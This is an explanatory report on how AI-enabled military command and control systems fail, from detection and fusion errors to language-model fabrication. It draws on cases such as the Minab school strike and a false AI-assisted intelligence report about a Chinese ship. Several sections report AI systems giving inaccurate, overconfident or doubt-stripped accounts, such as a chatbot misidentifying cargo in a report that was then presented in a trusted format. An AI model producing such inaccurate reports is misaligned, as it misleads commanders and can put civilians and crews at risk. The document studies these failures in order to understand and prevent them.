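# Failure Modes of AI-Enabled Military Command and Control Systems

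## What does AI do in military command and control, and what counts as a failure?

Command and control (C2) is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces, together with the people, procedures and equipment this requires. This definition is close to the official American wording. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), a study for Danish defence officials, quotes NATO's definition, which also includes carrying out orders. Day to day, C2 is the work of a headquarters, whose staff collect reports, keep a map current, work out options, write orders and check the results.

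Command sets the intent and the starting conditions, for example that two brigades will hold a river line until Thursday. Control changes those conditions as events unfold, for example by moving a battalion when the enemy appears at an unexpected ford. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, use this distinction partly because it leaves open who or what does each job. They point out that software can take over part of the work without anyone formally deciding that it should. A program that picks which sources to query in effect determines what information the commander can reason with.

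Most AI in headquarters is, at least officially, decision-support software, which gives commanders and staff information or recommendations but leaves the formal decision to them. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates the first such systems to the 1970s, when programmers built them from intricate decision trees. Much of that work has since shifted from hand-written rules to machine learning from data. The ambition to automate command is about as old. *Seeing, Knowing, and Deciding* (Reynolds, 2022) describes the US Army's chief of staff predicting, around 1970, an automated battlefield with commanders continually aware of all of it. Two large American programmes later pursued similar goals, the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s and then the Army's Future Combat System, and both fell well short. One of the weak points of Future Combat System was the automatic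 merging of data into a common operating picture, the shared display of where forces and other objects are and what they are doing.

### From sensor to order

Suppose a drone films a vehicle under trees beside a road. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes in detail what can happen next in a headquarters that uses Maven, the main American platform for targeting and battle management. It draws on public demonstrations, press reports, a journalist's book and unpublished documents from Palantir, which builds the platform.

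The first step is detection, in which a computer-vision model searches the video and draws a yellow box around anything it classes as a possible target. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. An analyst can then confirm or reject the label.

Fusion combines the detection with the headquarters' other data on that place, such as radar tracks, intercepted signals and the positions of its own units. The result is an icon on the common operating picture. The Maven installation at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

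The next step is to write this up. Wood and colleagues are careful to say only that vendors advertise language models for drafting reports and briefings. Maven has tools of this kind, including assistants that answer typed questions about documents and detections. In planning, the staff or a machine then gives the commander one or more courses of action (candidate plans). For tasking, a recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or batteries that could strike the vehicle. The user compares them by time, distance and fuel, gives the order from the same screen and watches the result. New video of the road then starts the cycle again, and the work from there on is mostly control.

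Alongside this chain, network defence software protects the networks that carry all the data, which an enemy will try to enter. The software looks for unusual traffic and can alert an administrator or disconnect a suspect machine by itself. If it disconnects a machine because of a false alarm, the map can go as blank as it would if a sensor had broken.

People are involved at several steps, but each mostly works from the previous step's output. The officer who compares strike options sees an icon and has to retrieve the original video to watch it.

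### The systems in use

Maven grew out of a 2017 project to apply machine learning to drone footage. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that it is in every US combatant command and describes a policy memo that makes it a program of record, with stable funding. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a senior official who said the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September. A month later the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). This saves staff a great deal of copying between screens, but a fault in Maven can now affect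 work that used to run on separate systems.

Most of the public performance figures come from officials. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the 2026 campaign against Iran. An assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, quoted by CSIS, found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched one of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. These figures measure output and don't include the share of detections or proposed targets that turned out to be wrong.

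Maven has used Anthropic's Claude as its language model. After a contract dispute in 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which requires vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products. Anthropic challenged the label in court. A central component of Maven may therefore change while the platform keeps its name.

GenAI.mil, by contrast, is a portal to commercial chat assistants for sensitive but unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok the following August. By then it had gained 1.7 million users, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports the higher September figure. Most of the work done on the portal is paperwork, but that includes planning and logistics, and a draft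 written there can end up in a staff product.

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control programme aims to replace the separate applications in command posts with a shared data layer that software from several companies can run on. Army units began trying prototypes in 2025. Meanwhile, Army schools are teaching the use of Maven, which is meant to automate tasks that officers used to do in older command-post software, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*.

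Less is public about the Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced in June 2026. An agent is a language model with memory and tools that let it pursue a goal over many steps. According to the official announcement, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The department says that the agents do not select or strike targets on their own. It is hard to tell how well the network works. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which include the Agent Network. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), an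 unnamed defence intelligence official outside the programme was enthusiastic about staff building their own agents but said that tracking each one's performance is a major challenge.

Other armed forces also have such systems. Rozouvan reports in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that NATO bought its own version of Maven after a procurement of only six months and expected to have it in use in May 2025. Israel's army has used Gospel and Lavender, which Trabucco and Larsen both treat as decision support. Gospel combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors to inform targeting decisions, and Lavender helps to identify combatants from patterns of behaviour.

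### Fault, error, failure

Engineers who study dependable computing distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which people often treat as the same thing in ordinary speech. A fault is a defect or other cause of an error. An error is an incorrect state inside the system. A failure is the incorrect service that the user then receives.

In a hypothetical case, a corps headquarters uses fusion software built on the assumption that every incoming report carries Greenwich time. All the headquarters' own sensors use Greenwich time, so the assumption causes no trouble for months. Then an allied drone unit joins, and its feed carries local time, two hours ahead of Greenwich, with no time zone attached. At noon local time the drone films enemy bridging vehicles at a river crossing. The software records the sighting as noon Greenwich time, which is two in the afternoon local time. The fault is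 the assumption about time zones, which was in the software before the drone unit joined. The error is the wrong time in the database. The failure occurs at two o'clock local time, when the operations officer looks at the map and sees a fresh icon at the crossing, though the sighting is two hours old and the vehicles are long gone.

The chain can break at either link. If no ally had joined, the fault would have stayed dormant, and if a second sensor had updated the track before anyone looked, the error would have disappeared without causing a failure. The chain can also start again in another system. If a planning tool takes its enemy positions from the map, the stale icon becomes a fault in that tool.

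A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system stops doing what it is meant to do. In this example, the failure mode is "old position shown as current", and a lost radio link or an overloaded server could each cause it. If the commander moves the reserve to the wrong crossing as a result, the failure has caused a disruption, meaning an effect on the work of command such as a false picture, a late decision or uncoordinated action. If the commander has no reserve to move, the same failure mode may have almost no effect. Separating failure modes from their causes and effects is useful because a repair has to remove the cause, while severity scales and measures of command effectiveness rank the effects.

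In 2003 an American Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado jet because, according to Trabucco and Larsen, its algorithms mistook the manoeuvring aircraft for a missile. In this scheme, the wrong classification was the error, and the false missile threat that the system then acted on or showed to its crew was the failure. The fault was whatever led the algorithms to confuse an aircraft's movements with a missile's.

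The software in the invented case could meet its specification, the list of what the buyer asked for, and still fail. Suppose the specification required the map to show each report within ten seconds of arrival, and testers confirmed that it did. The software would pass because the defect was in the specification, which didn't mention that reports might arrive in local time. It is therefore better to judge a failure by the service the user needed than by the contract alone.

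Speed can do the same damage even when every part works. The head of the US agency responsible for Maven's imagery work said in March 2026 that the system can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If a cell of 20 people split the reviews evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation. No source reports a cell working like this; the calculation only shows that a machine can meet a demanding output requirement and leave people too little time to review what it produces. Components that work separately can also conflict. Richard and colleagues describe a planning system that assigns supply, strikes and reconnaissance to separate agents, and they warn that individually valid outputs may conflict when combined. For example, a strike plan and a supply plan might each be sound but depend on the same trucks.

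### Three levels

Richard and colleagues place the difficulties of testing on three nested levels, which serve equally well for sorting failures.

The innermost level is the model, the trained system that classifies an image or produces text. Three weaknesses recur at this level. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use, as when a detector trained to find tanks on sand has to find them under snow. Poor calibration is a mismatch between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. In a well-calibrated system, about nine in ten detections marked 90 percent should be correct. Distribution shift can cause poor calibration, because a detector can keep reporting 90 percent confidence long after its accuracy has dropped. Fabrication, often called hallucination, is false content that a language model presents as fact, such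 as a convoy in an intelligence summary that no sensor recorded.

An agent adds memory, tools and a control loop that determines when to use them to the model. Testers need to check the agent's trajectory, which is the whole sequence of steps, tool calls and results it produces on one task, because a sound final answer may rest on a bad query five steps earlier. An agent can also retain information it has gathered, so its behavior may change after testing even if nobody has changed the code.

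The outermost level is the deployed system, which consists of the agents, the operators and the organisation they work in. The time-zone failure belongs at this level because the dormant fault did no harm until two armies connected their equipment. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, also belongs here. A new system also changes who decides what, who talks to whom and who knows what, and these changes can improve or degrade a headquarters even if the technology performs as before.

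Success at one level is weak evidence about the next. Test and evaluation (T&E) is the collection and analysis of evidence about how a system behaves, to judge whether it is fit for use. An assurance case sets out claims about the system, the evidence for them, and the argument that connects the two. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 publicly documented T&E practices, mostly American, British and NATO, and concluded that the argument fails for agents because the fielded system no longer resembles the tested one closely enough, even if the tests are good and the claims reasonable. They inferred this from the properties of agents and ran no experiments, and classified programmes may do better than the public record suggests. They recommend limiting claims to a mission envelope, the declared role and conditions within which a system is trusted to work, because evidence can support a claim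 that narrow. Outside the envelope, a headquarters needs a fallback mode, a simpler way of working that is often manual. In the invented case, this could be a paper map and a radio call to the unit at the crossing.

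## How does the picture of the battlefield go wrong?

Software produces an icon on the common operating picture in four steps. It detects an object, classifies it, tracks it over time and fuses the result with the headquarters' other information about that place. Each step has its own typical faults. Each also relies on the output of the step before, so an early mistake tends to reach the map as a normal-looking icon.

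### Detection and classification

A detector gives every candidate region of an image or radar return a score, and the map shows only what scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold puts more of the real vehicles on the map, along with more bushes and sheds mistaken for vehicles, and raising it does the reverse. Missed objects are very hard to notice, since an empty patch of map looks the same whether nothing is there or the detector missed something.

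On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone flew through the roof of a US command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. An Army review found that radar had not detected the drone and that no alarm sounded, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). About 20 minutes earlier a loudspeaker had announced "all clear", and the soldiers had taken off their helmets. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* adds that the defences intercepted most of the Iranian attacks in those hours. Neither account mentions AI, but an object that an AI detector misses would also be absent from the picture of the battlefield.

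A classifier usually has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it gives an object that isn't on the list the closest label available. If the list includes rocket launchers but not crane trucks, it may label a crane truck as a rocket launcher. A Patriot system made this general kind of error in 2003 when it mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile.

Published accuracy figures for fielded systems are scarce. According to one frequently repeated pair, Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, the Argentine defence university UNDEF's Spanish version of a Military Times article, credits the numbers to unnamed specialists. Bloomberg had already reported them in early 2024, citing the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, so they describe an older version of Maven. They also don't separate misses from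 false alarms.

### Tracking and fusion

A tracker predicts where each known object should be at the next sensor scan, searches the area around that point and attaches any detection it finds there to the existing track. If two trucks pass each other under a bridge, the tracker can swap their tracks, which moves the label "hostile" to the wrong truck. The software may also keep two tracks for a single column of vehicles if, for example, one of two radars has its own position wrong by 300 metres. The staff will then plan against twice the actual enemy force.

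A mix-up of track identities may have contributed to the loss of Iran Air Flight 655, which the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. The cruiser's computers matched their track of the airliner with another ship's track of the same aircraft and kept the other ship's track number. The cruiser's original number later went to a distant aircraft that was descending, while the airliner was climbing. *Criticality of Data Quality as Exemplified in Two Disasters* (Fisher and Kingma, 2001) discusses the possibility that the captain asked about the original number and received correct information about the distant aircraft instead of the airliner. The Navy's inquiry put more weight on stress in the ship's control room.

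Fusion can also count one source twice. Suppose a building is initially as likely as not to be a command post. A report then arrives that is four times as likely if the building is a command post than if it isn't. The odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80 percent. A second, independent report of the same strength raises the odds to 16:1, or about 94 percent. But if the second report is only a liaison officer's summary of the first, the probability should stay at 80 percent. Software that doesn't record where each report came from will show 94 percent, and a second summary will take it past 98. Maven has a great many feeds, and each additional feed gives the same original report another route into the system.

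Data can also go out of date when every sensor is working. A moving object's recorded position can be wrong within minutes, as with the bridging vehicles in the time-zone example. A building doesn't move, so its record can stay in a database for years without looking old, even if its occupants have completely changed.

### When conditions change

Distribution shift causes many of these faults. When leaves fall, fields flood, or the army moves from desert to farmland, a vehicle's outline and background no longer match what the model learned. Bloomberg reported that Maven's accuracy could fall from 60 percent to below 30 percent in snow.

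Enemy adaptation has the same effect, even when it isn't meant to deceive sensors. Russian crews in Ukraine welded sheet-metal sheds over their tanks to protect them from small drones. A detector trained on photographs from 2022 has no examples of tanks with this shape, so it misses them or assigns them to the wrong class. Tracking suffers too, because a tracker that loses an object for several looks in a row may drop its track and open a new one when the object reappears.

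Civilian satellite research offers cleaner measurements. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) trained models to identify how buildings and land are used from satellite images taken before 2013. The standard model was right about 60 percent of the time on test images from the same years, about 53 percent on images from 2016 onwards, and about 32 percent in Africa, the worst-scoring region. Those models are now old, and armies rarely publish comparable tests of their own detectors, so the size of the drop in a military system of 2025 or 2026 has to be inferred.

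Distribution shift also worsens calibration. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of estimating a model's confidence on increasingly corrupted test images. The estimates became less reliable as the corruption grew, and good calibration on clean images was a poor guide to calibration on corrupted ones. A system's confidence percentages may therefore be unreliable in new conditions even if they were well calibrated on familiar data.

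Suppose a staff agrees to display every detection above 80 percent confidence. In new terrain, an overconfident detector will put sheds on the map as tanks, and an underconfident one will leave real tanks off it. Fusion software can make this worse if it weights each source by its reported confidence, because an overconfident camera can then outweigh a correct radar reading.

### Why most alarms can be false

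Even a classifier that works as advertised can fill a map with false enemies if real ones are rare. If 100 of 10,000 tracked objects are hostile, a classifier that catches 95 percent of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest will flag 95 real enemies and 495 false ones.

| | Hostile | Not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
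| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged objects are hostile, so about five in six flags are wrong. A vendor could still truthfully call the classifier 95 percent accurate, because it labels 9,500 of the 10,000 objects correctly.

The result depends heavily on the base rate (the share of objects that really are hostile). If 1,000 of the 10,000 were hostile, the same classifier would flag 950 of them and 450 others, and about 68 percent of the flags would be right. So a unit could learn to trust the system at the front, where enemies are common, then take it to a city behind the lines and find that most of its flags are wrong, even though the software hasn't changed. Confidence figures calibrated for the front will also be far too high in the city.

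Cutting the rate of wrongful flags from 5 percent to 1 percent would help considerably, but about half of the flags would still be wrong. A second check would, in theory, help more. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, about 90 of the 95 hostile objects and 25 of the 495 others would still be flagged, so 78 percent of the remaining flags would be correct. Independence is hard to achieve because an analyst who looks at the same blurred frame, with the software's box already drawn around the object, will tend to make the same mistakes. At high tempo, the analyst may also have only seconds to decide.

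### Lavender

Lavender, the Israeli system that helps identify combatants from patterns of behaviour, is a rare case in which an error rate for flagged people has become public. The figure comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, which drew on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people. They also said that the army approved its use after staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found about 90 percent of the identifications correct.

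The remaining 10 percent is the share of marked people who were marked wrongly. The comparable figure in the example above is 84 percent, not 5 percent. If the 10 percent rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. That is far from certain, because the rate depends on the army's score threshold, which the officers said changed. It also depends on who counts as a militant, and one source said that the training data had included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run security ministry.

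Some of the mistakes the officers described resemble errors in tracking. Lavender marked people who had the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

The Israeli military disputed the central claim, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Its reply included no error rate, so the 10 percent figure depends on unnamed officers' accounts of one internal check.

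### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The fullest account of how this happened is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times also ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It draws on unnamed officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. Evidence about the weapon is public. ProPublica reports that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks.

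Counts of the dead differ by source. Iranian state media reported at least 175 in March (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) and 168 children and 14 adults by July (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN). Amnesty International counted 156 people, including 120 children (*US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, Straight Arrow News). Bloomberg's investigation put the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

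Little is officially settled. In March an unnamed official told NPR that a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026), but the government has not publicly accepted responsibility. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and said that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, the full US report has been nearly complete for months, and in October officials planned to hold it until after the November elections. Cohen's sources add that commanders never ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts re-examine all the intelligence. A US official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace that stage.

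A years-old error in the American target record led to the strike. The record still listed the school site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In 2013 the school building and a Revolutionary Guard naval base stood in one compound. By 2016 satellite images showed a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and wrote a note about them in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises earlier Los Angeles Times reporting, reports that the central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one.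 Staff reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody corrected its entry.

Old imagery may also have hidden the mistake. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites New York Times reporting that targeting staff used satellite pictures about seven years old that did not show the school. But a picture from early 2019 should show the fence and the football pitch, so either the pictures were older than reported or the signs of a school were visible and nobody recognised them.

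Three sources told CNN about a second set of warnings, which did reach senior commanders. The target systems flagged some Iranian records as badly out of date, and the commanders approved strikes on those targets anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. If they are right, linking the databases would have solved only part of the problem. That would have put the 2019 note in the target file, but commanders in a hurry might have ignored it too.

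Other checks were weak or missing. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. It is unclear whether anyone started target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

AI's part is harder to establish. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran. People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that the school was entered into Maven under its old classification and that Maven included it in the recommended targets for the first day. They also said that Maven had cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff had expected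 Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected this.

Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If so, Maven may have met its specification and still failed its users, as the fusion software did in the time-zone example. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-checks the intelligence behind a target for disqualifying facts and inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies.

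The role of Claude, the language model inside Maven, is even less certain. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had looked into whether any AI model was to blame. The newspaper wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and neither connects Claude to the Minab record.

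Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, attributes the strike mainly to human error, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the compound was probably on a target list that people had compiled over decades, and that analysts missed both the changes in the imagery and public information about the school. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have turned up the school. This explanation of the wrong label is persuasive, and nothing made public since contradicts it. But the article appeared six months before Bloomberg's, so Albergotti could not consider the claim that staff were counting on Maven to catch such errors.

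In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials likewise said that AI systems in the war had largely done what their programmers intended. An article in Lawfare accepts that bad data probably led to the Minab strike but argues that AI spreads the effects of bad data faster and further. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If, purely for illustration, one target record in a hundred had been as out of date as Minab's, about ten of those strikes would have hit the wrong kind of site.

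## How do language models fail when they write intelligence reports and plans?

The target record for the Minab school was wrong before it reached Maven. A language model can also introduce mistakes, because it writes new text instead of passing on a stored entry. It may fabricate a fact, leave out doubts expressed in its sources, answer the same question differently on different days, or write a plan that reads well but no unit could carry out.

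### Fabrication

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose an officer asks which battalion is guarding a bridge, and none of the documents the model can search name the battalion. In the model's training data, such sentences usually continue with a battalion's number, so a number is a likely continuation here too. The prediction step doesn't check that number against a record of where units are.

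Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute fabrication partly to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. They show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. The positions of enemy units and the contents of ships are probably similar, because one battalion's location is little help in working out another's.

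They also blame the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30 percent chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by saying "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess. If a wrong answer lost three points instead, a guess with probability *p* of being right would score *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 75 percent. For an intelligence report, the threshold should often be higher. If a false report does 19 times as much harm as a true one does good, a report is worth sending only if it is at least 95 percent likely to be true.

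Giving the model documents to search reduces fabrication but doesn't eliminate it. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested commercial legal research tools that looked up real cases before answering, and found that they hallucinated on between 17 and 33 percent of the questions. Some of these answers cited a real case that didn't support the claim. The military equivalent would be a summary that reports a convoy and cites a real drone report that doesn't mention one. An officer who only checks that the report exists will miss the mistake. Those legal tools are two years old and armies don't publish similar tests, so the current rate in intelligence work is unknown.

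### How doubt disappears

Under the common analytic standards of American intelligence agencies, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent. Analysts must also describe the quality of their sources and distinguish the underlying information from their own judgements. A language model's summary can lose these probabilities, source descriptions and distinctions without inventing any facts.

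A language model can leave out an analyst's uncertainty when it shortens a report. For example, an analyst might report that a ship's manifest lists industrial pumps, with a 60 percent chance that they are a type suited to enriching uranium and, if they are, a 50 percent chance that they are meant for a weapons programme. The chance that both are true is 30 percent, so the weapons explanation is "unlikely". If a language model shortens the report to "the ship is carrying pumps suited to uranium enrichment, possibly for a weapons programme", it leaves out the first doubt and reduces the second to a vague "possibly". That word may also be lost if someone shortens the text again for a briefing slide.

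*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models for a related tendency to draw broader conclusions than the original research did. For example, a summary might turn a result about the patients in one trial into a result about patients in general. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain such broad claims, and asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse. The study covered scientific texts and models from early 2025 or before, but intelligence reports depend just as heavily on small qualifying words.

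Readers of standard intelligence reports have learned to expect that an analyst checked the sources before filling in the familiar layout. A language model can reformat any text into that layout in seconds, including another model's guess. When it does, readers can no longer infer much from the layout about how carefully anyone checked the contents.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the claim was false and that AI had helped to produce the report.

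The error began when an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's manifest. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and reached the wrong conclusion about the material on board.

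The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. This step could make the claim look more reliable without adding any evidence. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that decision-makers are used to treating documents in this format as reliable. The accounts don't mention any label telling readers that a chatbot had identified the cargo.

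The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how it had been written and called off the operation. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* adds that they checked the original data and found inconsistencies in the identification of the cargo. The reason they looked again is not public. It matters because a routine check would be evidence that the safeguards worked, though late, while one officer's hunch would mean that the ship's crew and the boarding party were lucky.

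All of this rests on unnamed sources. Four people told CNN that the military had moved towards intercepting the ship. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* attributes the detail about armed personnel preparing to board to only two of them, while Ynetnews attributes it to all four. Unnamed sources also said that aircraft were already in the air. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about a war is a judgement about what China would have done, which nobody can check now.

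CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. There may be little difference between the two; a former senior official told the network that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". Perfil notes that the ship's name and the exact date are not public either.

No official has confirmed the incident. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. A Defense Department official later neither confirmed nor denied the story in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, saying that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning" and is committed to rigorously verifying all intelligence inputs.

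Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate this case and the Minab strike. Their letter, described in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, relies on public reports and refers to a "potential AI-hallucination", so it doesn't independently confirm either case. The senators also want to know whether other serious failures of AI-enabled targeting have stayed secret. One of CNN's sources said the ship was not an isolated case, but gave no number.

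The public facts fit several explanations of the mistake. Most of the coverage calls it a hallucination, which is plausible, since the chatbot may have invented the nuclear connection. It may instead have read a correct manifest and misjudged an ordinary industrial part, or combined the manifest with an intercepted message about a different shipment, which would be closer to the fusion errors that put false icons on a map. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst in its summary line. These explanations call for different fixes. A rule that every claim must cite a source might catch an invention, but it would do little about a real intercept matched to the wrong ship.

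Officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools and share no single standard for verifying AI-generated information before acting on it. The analyst and the first commanders to see the report didn't question it, which is a separate matter of human supervision.

### Different answers to the same question

If the analyst had asked the chatbot again, the answer might have been different. Most chatbots choose each token partly at random, favoring more probable tokens, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. One different word early in an answer can change the rest of it.

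Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token, its answers can vary. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, He (2025) asked a large open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. They were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". The answers varied because the server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch slightly changes the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks. In a busy headquarters, an answer could therefore depend on how many other people were using the system at the time. He also showed that engineers can remove this effect, though the model then runs more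 slowly.

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave five models a military crisis, let them recommend actions in their own words, and scored how much the answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. All five were inconsistent, and some pairs of recommendations had almost nothing in common. Even with random sampling turned off (temperature zero), rewording the question without changing its meaning often caused larger differences than sampling had. So two officers who describe the same crisis in slightly different words may bring their commander different advice without knowing that their wording affected it.

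The models in that study are more than two years old, and newer ones may answer more consistently. Some variety is also useful to a planning staff, which normally wants several distinct courses of action. Variety becomes a problem when the staff asks once and assumes the system would give the same answer again.

Inconsistency can help expose fabrication. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) had models answer each question several times and grouped the answers by meaning. Answers that varied widely in meaning were a useful warning that a model was making things up. If a model is asked ten times which battalion is at the bridge and gives seven different numbers, the staff should ignore all of them. But the method can't catch an error the model makes every time. A model that relied on the old target record might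 have given the same wrong answer about the Minab compound however many times it was asked.

### Plans that read well but don't work

A plan is harder to get right than a summary because its steps depend on one another. If engineers finish repairing a bridge at six in the morning, a tank battalion can't cross it at four. So a planner has to track what is true after each step, including where every unit is, how much fuel it has and which roads are open. A language model can produce the headings and confident phrasing of an operations order without reliably tracking any of this.

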